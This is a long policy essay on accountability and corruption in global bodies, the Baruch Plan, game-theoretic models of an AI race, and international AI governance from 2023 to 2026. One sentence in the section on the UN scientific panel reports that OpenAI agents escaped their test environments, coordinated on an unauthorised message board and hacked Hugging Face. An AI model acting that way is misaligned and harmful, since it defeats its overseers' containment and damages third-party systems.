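# Global authorities, state competition and corruption: the record of the United Nations and international sport, and what it implies for governing frontier AI

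## What accountability means for a body above the state, and why rival states hold back

A global authority is a body that makes or applies rules across national borders. Governments have created many by treaty, and private associations have created others, including the federations that run world sport. Since 1946 governments have considered putting powerful new technologies under a common authority, first atomic energy, later deep-seabed mining, and now frontier AI (the most capable AI models at a given time). The leading states have usually refused, or have bypassed the authority once it existed. One reason they give is that global bodies are bureaucratic, captured by their members or corrupt. Judging that complaint requires a few concepts from law, political science and game theory.

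### The UN, the EU and FIFA

The United Nations is an international organisation that states created by treaty, and its members are governments. On most matters, its General Assembly can only make recommendations. The Security Council can make decisions that bind every member, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. European Union law on trade, competition and much else binds even governments that voted against it, so in those fields the EU is supranational in the strict sense. FIFA, which runs world football, is a private non-profit association under Swiss law, and its members are national football associations.

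Hooghe and Marks (2014), who estimated how much authority 72 international organisations held in 2010, distinguish two ways states give up power. States pool it by giving up the national veto and accepting majority votes, and delegate it by handing a task to an independent body, such as a secretariat or a court. EU members do both extensively, while UN members delegate plenty of work to the secretariat but rarely agree to be bound by a majority vote.

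| | Who chooses the head | Who pays | Who audits | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN | The General Assembly, on the Security Council's recommendation | Member governments | A board of three national auditors, plus internal auditors | Staff, in the UN's own tribunals; nobody in a national court unless the UN waives immunity |
| EU (Commission) | National leaders propose, the European Parliament elects | Mostly member governments, plus customs duties | The European Court of Auditors | Governments, EU institutions and, within limits, firms and citizens, in the EU's Court of Justice |
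| FIFA | A congress of national associations, with one vote each | Broadcasters, sponsors and ticket buyers | A private audit firm | Members, mainly through sports arbitration; others in ordinary courts |

Immunity is a legal protection that stops national courts from trying an international organisation or its officials. The usual argument for it is that a host government could otherwise use its police and judges to bully a body that belongs to everyone. But immunity may also leave people harmed by the organisation with no court to go to. FIFA has no such immunity, and prosecutors can charge its officials like anyone else. For a long time, though, Swiss law required little of it. Pielke points out in *Obstacles to accountability in international sports governance* that some kinds of private-sector bribery were still legal in Switzerland in 2006.

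### Standards, information, sanctions

A power-holder is accountable when others can set standards for it, find out what it did, and penalize it if it fell short. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane 2005) gives a similar definition, but adds that both sides must accept the standards and the judge's right to judge. In this sense, an invasion may punish a government without holding it to account. The paper also distinguishes accountability from checks and balances, which work beforehand. A president's veto stops a law from passing, whereas impeachment punishes a president for something already done.

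Grant and Keohane describe two views of who has the right to hold an institution to account. On the delegation view, it is those who gave the institution its power. On the participation view, it is those who have to live with its decisions. In a national democracy, voters belong to both groups, so the question rarely arises. For the World Bank the groups differ, since the governments that fund and control it are mostly not those of the poor people its projects affect. Much of the argument over "unaccountable" global bodies comes from people using the word in these two different senses.

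Grant and Keohane find seven mechanisms at work in world politics:

- **Hierarchical.** A superior can demote or dismiss a subordinate, as the UN Secretary-General can with UN staff.
- **Supervisory.** States oversee an organisation and its head. The executive boards of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) do this.
- **Fiscal.** Funders cut the money, for example when a government withholds its UN dues.
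- **Legal.** A court restricts or punishes an official or an agency. The International Criminal Court is the standard example.
- **Market.** Investors and consumers take their money elsewhere, as the campaign against sweatshops threatened Nike with in the late 1990s.
- **Peer.** Similar organisations judge each other's work. In 1995 Greenpeace accused Shell of planning to sink a rig holding 5,000 tons of oil, and an independent marine certifier later broadly confirmed Shell's far lower figure.
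- **Public reputational.** Prestige drains away even where no other penalty is available. The United States lost some of its power to persuade by acting alone.

Grant and Keohane conclude from this list that bodies such as the UN and the World Bank are among the most accountable actors in world politics, more so than big companies, campaign groups or powerful states. Governments supervise these bodies closely and fund them. But the bodies answer mainly to powerful governments, and hardly at all to ordinary people. The ranking compares types of organisation, so it doesn't show that any of them answers well for a particular wrong. Grant and Keohane also deny that the accountability mechanisms work "optimally, or even very well".

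Private federations fare worse on accountability. *How can FIFA be held accountable?* (Pielke, 2013) asks whether the same seven mechanisms could hold FIFA to account and answers "not easily". At the time, the pay of the UN Secretary-General (about $240,000) and of Nestlé's chief executive was public, but FIFA refused to disclose its president's. Sponsors could have pressed FIFA, but they showed little interest as long as football stayed popular.

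### From the citizen to the secretariat

Büthe, in *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations*, reports that delegation is usually defined as a revocable "grant of authority" from a principal to an agent who acts on the principal's behalf. At the UN, several such grants form a chain. Citizens elect a government, which appoints a delegate. The delegate sits on committees that supervise the secretariat, and the secretariat hires staff and signs contracts.

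Information has to travel back up the same chain, and some is lost at each link. The official who signed a contract for trucks knows what the trucks cost and who else bid. The delegate sees a line in an annual report that the secretariat wrote about itself. The minister at home reads a page of briefing on the whole organisation. The voter hears about the contract only if something goes badly wrong, and then has one vote every few years to cover the trucks, taxes, schools and everything else. If half of what mattered were lost at each of the three links, an eighth would reach the voter.

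Governments also have weak incentives to hold international bodies to account. Dreher and Lang's review of the research, *The Political Economy of International Organizations* (2016), finds that voters are among the least influential of the groups that shape these bodies. A government that investigates a UN agency does all the work but shares the benefit with every other member, so each waits for someone else to do it. Some governments would also rather not investigate. Countries with a temporary seat on the Security Council receive more American aid and get IMF loans with fewer conditions, which suggests that the large shareholders use these institutions for favours. Politicians can also benefit from unclear responsibility by blaming an international body for an unpopular policy they wanted anyway. The political theorist Robert Dahl argued in *Can international organizations be democratic?*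 (1999) that such bodies cannot be democratic.

### Corruption, and why known cases are a poor measure of it

Corruption is the abuse of entrusted power for private gain, and the private gain distinguishes it from other failings. An official who takes a bribe to pick a supplier is corrupt, while one who overpays the same supplier through carelessness has wasted money, and one who ignores a warning has been negligent. A soft loan to an ally of the lender's largest shareholder is political bias. These other failings can do harm, sometimes more than a bribe does, but they call for different remedies. Patronage is a borderline case, because a leader who hands out money or posts to the people whose votes keep him in office may not be breaking any rule.

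Corruption records include only the cases that someone detected and reported. Suppose one organisation has 100 corrupt deals and detects 5 per cent of them, while another has 20 and detects half. The records will show 5 cases in the first and 10 in the second, so the second will look twice as corrupt even though it had a fifth as many corrupt deals.

The Joint Inspection Unit, which inspects the whole UN system, put reported fraud there at about 0.03 per cent of revenue, compared with 1 to 5 per cent in the public and private sectors (JIU, 2016). It concluded that underreporting or failure to detect fraud "could be significant and endemic". The comparison is rough, because outside figures of this kind often include an estimate of undetected fraud. Still, better behaviour is unlikely to explain a gap of thirtyfold or more.

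Newer evidence points the same way. The UN's internal auditor, the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), examined the refugee agency UNHCR in its *Audit of arrangements for fraud prevention, detection and response* (2026). It found that UNHCR had reported 188 fraud cases and $3.2 million in losses for 2021 to 2024. The agency was spending about $5 billion a year, so reported losses were roughly 0.016 per cent of spending. A loss rate of 1 per cent would have meant $200 million. The auditors also found that UNHCR had never carried out an organisation-wide assessment of its fraud risk. It had rated partner organisations in Ethiopia, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Chad as low-risk although earlier audits had found warning signs, and some of its policies classed theft and embezzlement as general misconduct rather than fraud. These findings don't prove that $200 million went missing, but they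 make the reported $3.2 million a very poor guide to actual losses.

Scandals can also exaggerate how corrupt one body is compared with others. A police raid or a determined investigator can bring many cases to light at once, and that body then looks worse than one that no prosecutor can reach. Allegations usually become public before any conviction, and some never lead to one.

### Two states and a dangerous technology

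State competition is rivalry in which each state fears that restraint will give the other an advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works through an example in which two countries each decide whether to pause or race ahead on frontier AI. The numbers are illustrative, not measured. Survival is worth 1 to each country and sole control of the technology is worth 4. The two share control equally unless one races alone and takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2.

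If both pause, each therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that races alone gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. In the full table, A's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A races** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

A does better by racing, whether B pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or races (1.0 against 0.6). The same is true for B, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

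Inspection can remove the incentive to cheat on a joint pause. Suppose that if one country catches the other cheating, it restarts its own programme and both fall back to 1.0. The cheat gets 3.2 if it escapes discovery and 1.0 if it doesn't, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches about 32 per cent. The threat to restart is credible because the injured country prefers 1.0 to the 0.6 it gets by continuing to pause alone. A further penalty can make up for weaker inspection. If the chance of discovery were only 20 per cent, a fine or sanction that left a discovered cheat 1.3 worse off would be enough, provided that somebody could impose it.

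At the 32 per cent threshold, a cheat would still succeed about two times in three, so inspection of that quality deters a government that weighs the odds but does little against one that is set on cheating. Inspection also costs money, and neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the deal. In Gan's example, chips keep accumulating during the pause. A secret programme in the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start, but under 6 months after two years. Inspectors therefore have to work faster, which costs more, and after about month 19 inspection costs more than the agreement is worth.

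Different payoffs produce different games. If the danger from a lone racer is 40 per cent instead of 20, racing alone yields 2.2, less than the 2.5 from a joint pause. Neither country then wants to break a pause it trusts the other to keep, though each will still race if it expects the other to. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call this situation "Trust". If the danger from two racers also rises to 70 per cent, pausing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Their model also allows for unequal countries, in which case the leader may prefer to pause while the laggard races because it sees its only chance to overtake. They think the room for a stable pause is small but growing as governments and publics take the danger more seriously.

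It is also possible that no deal would benefit both sides. For a single round, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives two reckless players 2 each and two careful players 1 each. Game theorists call this Deadlock, and inspectors can't help because neither side wants the joint caution they would protect. In the experiment, however, the risk of disaster builds up over many rounds, and once the maximum risk passes about 13 per cent, joint caution becomes the better outcome. Much of the dispute over AI agreements is about which of these sets of payoffs describes the world.

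### Why a state says no

A government may reject a common authority because it fears that the other side will cheat. Inspections could ease that fear, but they can also reveal more than whether a state is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that access good enough to prove compliance often exposes the inspected state to attack. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses. The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

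A government may also refuse because it is ahead and wants to stay ahead. Some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting rough parity. *When the world's at stake*, a commentary in War on the Rocks, warns that an AI race that might end in a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for agreement. Better inspection won't persuade a state that expects to win, which would need a share of the gains or a greater fear of catastrophe.

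Distrust of the authority itself is a separate objection, though critics usually raise it together with the others. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, attacked the idea of a US-only moratorium on superintelligence, warning that it would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute may well have been referring to American bureaucracies.

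A government can raise this objection sincerely or use it as cover for wanting to keep a lead, and outsiders can't easily tell which. The objection still matters, because corruption can change the payoffs. Suppose an inspectorate catches 40 per cent of cheats, above the 32 per cent needed to deter cheating in Gan's example. If bribed or frightened officials suppress a quarter of its findings, the effective rate drops to 30 per cent, and cheating becomes worthwhile again.

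## The Baruch Plan of 1946 and the failure to put atomic energy under one authority

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful and eliminating atomic weapons. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, asked five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, to work out what international control would require. They wrote a plan in just over seven weeks. Historians call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the supervising committee, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

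### Why inspection alone would not do

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the idea of relying on inspectors to enforce a ban on atomic weapons, because a power programme and a bomb programme share most of their steps. A country that lawfully mined uranium and ran reactors would already have much of what it needed for a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge its intentions.

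Inspection would also take many people. By one estimate in the report, a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants doubted that good engineers would want such a dreary job. Inspectors who did no research of their own might not recognise a plant that worked on an unfamiliar principle. The consultants also thought it unavoidable that some governments would threaten or bribe inspectors, or be accused of doing so.

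The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed taking dangerous atomic work away from governments altogether. This looked feasible because every chain reaction foreseeable at the time needed uranium. According to the report, the problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy could be produced from common materials such as clay or iron.

### How the Authority would have worked

An Atomic Development Authority, set up under the UN with its own charter, would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and of thorium, a metal that reactors can convert into bomb material. It would run the mines and refineries and keep searching the world for new deposits. It would also own and operate the plants that made bomb material, including the American ones at Hanford and Oak Ridge. Only the Authority would be allowed to research atomic explosives, so that no government would know more about them than the Authority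 did.

Governments and companies could do the rest under licence, including running research reactors and, in time, power stations. The Authority would lease them fuel that it had "denatured", meaning mixed with another isotope so that it could run a reactor but not readily make a bomb. Scientists criticised this idea soon after the proposal was published, as did General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project. Zaidi and Dafoe's study of the episode, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), concludes that the planners relied on denaturing even though it was speculative, and that later experience did not bear it out.

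Inspection would become much simpler because only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium or run a separation plant. Any such mine or plant run by anyone else would be a violation, whatever its owner intended. The Authority's engineers would see how operators were using licensed reactors when they visited to give technical advice. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government to let the Authority's staff in.

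The Authority would have no army able to defend its plants. The consultants wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its own soil would gain no lead over its rivals. A seizure would also warn the other countries.

The United States would give up its advantages in stages, first in raw materials, then in production plants, and finally in explosives. The consultants set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. They reassured American readers that if the plan collapsed partway, their country would still be in a favourable position.

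Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the UN Commission, presented a revised version on 14 June 1946. The main addition was punishment, which went well beyond what Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended, as the Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes. In the speech, which Atomic Archive reproduces as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he asked for fixed penalties for five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
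- possessing or separating bomb material illegally
- seizing the Authority's property or a plant it had licensed
- wilfully interfering with its work
- running dangerous projects without a licence or in breach of one

Under the plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender. Baruch argued that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working and the penalties were in place.

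### The Soviet plan: ban first, control later

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. According to a cable (*Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs*, 1946), he read out a draft treaty under which governments would promise not to use or make atomic weapons and would destroy their stocks within three months. One committee would then consider how to exchange scientific information, and another policing and sanctions. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report held by the National Library of New Zealand, adds that each country would have six months to pass its own laws punishing violations.

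| | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | Agree a charter, then survey uranium and thorium | Ban the bomb by treaty |
| Dangerous plants | The Authority runs them | Governments keep them |
| American bombs | Go once controls and penalties work | Go within three months |
| Punishment | Penalties fixed by treaty, with no veto | National laws; any Security Council sanctions subject to veto |

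The Soviet Union had no bombs to destroy, so its plan would have ended the American lead while requiring it to give up little at first. The United States would have disarmed without any means of checking that nobody else was building a bomb. In July Gromyko called the American emphasis on inspection greatly exaggerated and said that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, another press report of the time. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, answered that thirty countries had signed the 1925 protocol against gas and germ warfare, yet all the major states had gone on researching these weapons and held large stocks, according to Papers Past's *Soviet’s Proposal*.

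On 30 December, ten members of the Commission approved a report recommending an international system of control and inspection without a veto, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. In a cable that day, the Australian delegation listed Gromyko's objections: the report did not place the control system within the Security Council, its veto proposals amounted to rewriting the UN Charter, and a ban on atomic weapons should have come first. The abstentions could not block the report in the Commission, but it then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Council was still discussing it in February 1947, and no agreement followed.

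### Why it failed

The order of steps was a serious obstacle. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were that Washington didn't know how far Soviet research had got or how much uranium the country had. The American plan asked Moscow to reveal both early, while the United States kept its bombs, factories, bombers and bases. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could quit after the survey of raw materials having given up little. They treat the survey as a feature of Baruch's plan, but the consultants had already made control of raw materials the Authority's first job. Gromyko's sequence moved the risk to the United States. Under either plan, one country would have had to hold back before it could trust the other to do so, which is the worst position in Gan's example of the two racing states.

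A better timetable might not have produced an agreement. The United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union didn't, so it was hard to find concessions of equal weight. Zaidi and Dafoe think a bargain would have been easier between countries of roughly equal military strength.

The veto attracted far more attention than it deserved. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought Baruch's fight over it was pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, cooperation at the UN would collapse anyway, and the other signatories could respond as they saw fit, by war if necessary. A veto might have mattered more if the offender were a small state under a permanent member's protection. Baruch had made so much of the issue in public that he had little room to compromise. Even if he had compromised, the two governments would still have disagreed about disarmament and access.

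Access was probably harder to settle than the veto. Stalin opposed letting foreign missions into the country, and a survey of Soviet mines and plants could have served as a target list. The worry was realistic because several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, argued in the late 1940s for using force before the Soviet Union got the bomb. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection can expose a state to attack. That risk would have been greater under the Authority, whose staff would have worked permanently inside the country and run some of its most sensitive industries.

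The American monopoly also made Washington less interested in a deal. Many officials expected it to last for years, and Groves likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The consultants had expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, less than three and a half years after they reported. American planners didn't know how small their own arsenal was. A war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven. In *Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, a later speech to the General Assembly, a Soviet delegate blamed the failure chiefly on the United States and its belief that it could keep the monopoly.

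By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American administration had lost whatever hope it had in the talks and continued them for propaganda. A telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow fits that reading. In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, Smith (1946) called Gromyko's proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and suggested ways of "boldly recapturing moral ascendancy".

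The Soviet Union wasn't negotiating in earnest either. Historians believe that Stalin was committed to building a bomb from August 1945 and was unlikely to accept any international control. Gromyko said much the same forty years later. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, documents from Stalin's files show that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. If Stalin would have refused any terms, the talks did not fail because of the order of steps in the American offer, even though that order was a flaw.

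Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They doubt that better policymaking would have changed the result. They can imagine a different outcome only under unlikely circumstances, such as Stalin dying in 1945, far less rivalry over Europe and Asia, or leaders much more worried about an arms race ten or twenty years ahead. They also caution that historians know less about the Soviet side than the American one.

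### Who would control the Authority?

Moscow objected that the United States would capture the Authority, and corruption played little part in the dispute. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote in 1946 that any such organisation would in reality probably be American. He had good grounds for this view, since Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico all backed Baruch's approach at the Commission's June meeting, and in December every member except the Soviet Union and Poland voted for the report. The Soviet government therefore wanted control to stay under the Security Council, where it could block decisions it disliked.

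The American consultants instead thought a UN body, perhaps the Security Council itself, could oversee the Authority much as Congress and the Bureau of the Budget oversaw federal agencies. The Authority would recruit staff from many countries, and governments would have enough direct contact with it to know what it was doing. The consultants left the details for later and saw no problem that could not be solved. In his speech, Baruch named no overseer but said that a charter should set out the Authority's powers and limitations.

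The comparison with Congress leaves out the main difficulty, which is that Washington and Moscow would not both have trusted the Security Council to oversee the Authority, with or without the veto. A congressional committee can investigate an agency or cut its budget by majority vote, but any permanent member of the Council could have vetoed such a step against an Authority it found useful. Without the veto, control would have passed to a majority that usually sided with Washington.

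### The limits of the precedent, and the IAEA

Zaidi and Dafoe find the episode somewhat encouraging, because a government with a monopoly on a powerful weapon seriously considered giving it up. They find that radical plans can win wide support, even from sceptics, but that the support may be shallow or cynical. They also warn against reading too much into a single case, since one large shock might have changed the outcome.

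Zaidi and Dafoe's comparison with AI has several limits. Governments controlled and paid for early nuclear technology, whereas private companies develop most AI. AI is already used throughout the economy, and much of the knowledge behind it is public. Bomb tests and the nuclear supply chain are easier to monitor than AI development. A country that can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from further weapons, but further advances in AI may continue to bring an advantage. Some differences make agreement on AI look easier. Zaidi and Dafoe think today's great powers know more about each other and are less directly opposed than Washington and Moscow were. But the negotiators of 1946 had just lived through a world war and seen the bomb destroy two cities, and governments may have to act on a future technology without such a warning.

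The UN dissolved its Commission in 1952. In 1957 governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) describes as much weaker than the authority Baruch wanted. Governments and companies, rather than the IAEA, run the mines and production plants. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check that none of it goes into weapons. The agency can report breaches to the Security Council, where the permanent members still have vetoes.

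## Attempts to govern AI internationally, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, governments held a series of summits on AI and set up a scientific panel and a yearly conference at the UN. The United States and China also agreed to hold regular talks and open a channel for AI incidents. Governments have created nothing like the IAEA for AI, and none of these arrangements lets anyone inspect a laboratory or stop a company from training a model. The United States opposed the two UN bodies even though they lack these powers.

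### From Bletchley Park to the Security Council

In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration was not binding, but it started a series of summits. In March 2024 the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, which passed by consensus.

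The mood changed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. At the Paris summit that February, Vice President J.D. Vance tried to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity", as Michael Kratsios later put it. Kratsios heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and has made most of the American statements on global AI governance.

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the resolution passed by consensus, so the United States did not vote against it. The panel writes a yearly assessment based on existing research, and the Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments and others. *What the UN Global Dialogue on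 AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the Dialogue's subjects as safe development, the needs of developing countries, the compatibility of national rules, and the social and economic effects of AI.

The consensus had ended by February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and the Assembly approved the 40 names by 117 to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The experts serve in a personal capacity until February 2029.

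In July 2026 the panel published a preliminary report, and the Dialogue held its first meeting in Geneva. In September the panel published a brief on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The brief described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes the brief and the UN meetings held in September. In the General Assembly's annual debate, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, whereas five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier.

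On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI. France, which held the Council's presidency, called the meeting. It argued that AI is a matter of international security because it puts expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry within reach of more people. Executives of three leading AI companies briefed the Council, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

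The speakers wanted more international agreements and systems than the UN had established. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their requests. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems for governments to assess frontier models.

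On 24 November, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, went further and told the Council that governments should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He said they should work towards a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight", and he wanted the companies held to account, as the makers of aircraft and medicines are.

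### The American objection

Kratsios rejected such a framework a year before Guterres asked for it. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism*, a critical commentary, quotes his September 2025 statement against efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI". He spoke at the Security Council on 24 September, the day before the UN launched the Dialogue. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, which praised the speech, summarised its two messages as being that the UN would not dictate American policy and that the United States would lead the world in AI in perpetuity.

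The second statement came at the AI summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 (SpaceDaily, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). "We totally reject global governance of AI", Kratsios told the delegates, arguing that AI could not bring a brighter future if it was "subject to bureaucracies and centralized control". He also complained that the UN Dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear", and described international efforts of this kind as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination" (Kratsios, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

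By September 2026 his tone had softened a little. He said the United States was committed to dialogue, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He gave this warning to the Security Council and repeated it online, where he also rejected "a globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

The American delegate at the February vote gave the most specific reasons. She objected "with sovereignty in mind" and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should stick to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate technologies that would "determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". She therefore stated the competitive motive explicitly.

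Sovereignty is a weak objection to the existing bodies. The panel summarises research, the Dialogue is a discussion, and the United States could veto any binding decision in the Security Council. The Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, also appealed to sovereignty in August 2025, yet it supported the resolution. The objection makes more sense as a worry about later steps, which is what Kratsios meant by "drift". That worry has some basis, since Guterres said in his November speech that he wants the two bodies to lead to a framework with independent oversight.

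This idea of sovereignty also suits American commercial interests. In New Delhi, Kratsios defined "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best technology available, after telling his audience that the best was American. He then announced financing for countries that buy American technology, through bodies including the Export-Import Bank, and a programme to send technical volunteers to help them use it. A country that exports AI does better if its customers write their own light rules than if they adopt strict common rules. Kratsios may well believe that local rules are also better for the customers.

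The complaint about bureaucracy is at least consistent with the administration's domestic aims, as Kratsios favours updating existing rules sector by sector. But a panel that publishes one report a year has almost no power to slow anything down, and if it is "purely symbolic", it does little harm.

The mandate objection fared worst, because events in September 2026 came close to testing it. The American delegate had told the UN to concentrate on peace and security. France then took frontier AI to the Security Council, the body responsible for both, and limited the meeting to security risks. Kratsios took part but gave the same warning about global governance, so his objection doesn't depend on which part of the UN is discussing AI.

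Neither the New Delhi speech nor the reported American statement at the February vote mentions corruption. Ukraine, however, worried about capture at that vote. It supported the panel but abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated, who it said had close links to Russian state institutions and helped run a large state-owned bank. Ukraine called this a potential conflict of interest.

### What China, the developing countries and Europe want

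China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to 东南网's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He also asked for a global framework with broad support, more say for developing countries, open-source development, and human control over final decisions about the use of force. He criticised governments that form exclusive technological blocs and make others choose sides. China Daily (2026) reported that he had called the UN a broad platform for consultation on AI a few weeks earlier.

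China has also set up its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025. Fu told the Council that the organisation now existed in Shanghai, was the first intergovernmental organisation for AI, and was open to more members. This fits awkwardly with his support for the UN as the main channel, since a separate organisation gives China influence that it would have to share at the UN.

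China's requests suit a country that is behind in chips and faces American export controls. A norm against exclusive blocs would be an argument against those controls. Open-source development would help Chinese companies, which publish many of the leading open models. At the February vote China asked the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries with less technology, as a "core issue", a request that would win it support among the Group of 77. China has offered to support a universal forum, but Fu's speech, as reported, proposed no inspections and no limits on frontier models.

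The Group of 77 wants access to AI and a say in how it is governed. In August 2025, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the group, asked for "full inclusion of developing countries" and for solid help in building their own capacity. He added that the group had been flexible in the negotiations but had not given up its priorities. Uruguay, speaking for the group in February, regretted that a vote had been called. Few of these countries have a company near the frontier, so limits on frontier models would do them little harm unless they made AI more expensive or harder to get.

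European governments put most weight on the panel's independence. Denmark, speaking for the EU in August 2025, said the consensus showed the UN was still relevant. Cyprus, speaking for the EU in February, called independence essential to the panel's legitimacy, and Canada, Australia, South Korea, Israel and others joined its statement. Britain asked the experts to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. Spain and Costa Rica had led the negotiations on the resolution, and Spain offered to host the first meeting.

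Europe also has an interest in common standards for frontier models. The EU already regulates AI, and its companies are mostly behind the American and Chinese leaders. Common standards would therefore apply mainly to foreign laboratories and extend to other firms a burden that European firms already carry. The requests from Altman and Amodei are harder to explain this way, because their companies are among the leaders. Still, a leading company can gain from rules that also bind its rivals, and each may fear what the others will do.

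### The channel between Washington and Beijing

While the United States was resisting the UN bodies, it was negotiating with China. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Fudan University's AI governance centre credits the visit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two countries (Fudan University, 2026). In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials to prepare for Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

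Xi's visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, began on the day of the Security Council briefing. Each government then published its own account of what they had agreed. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, in which AI comes seventh.

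| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |

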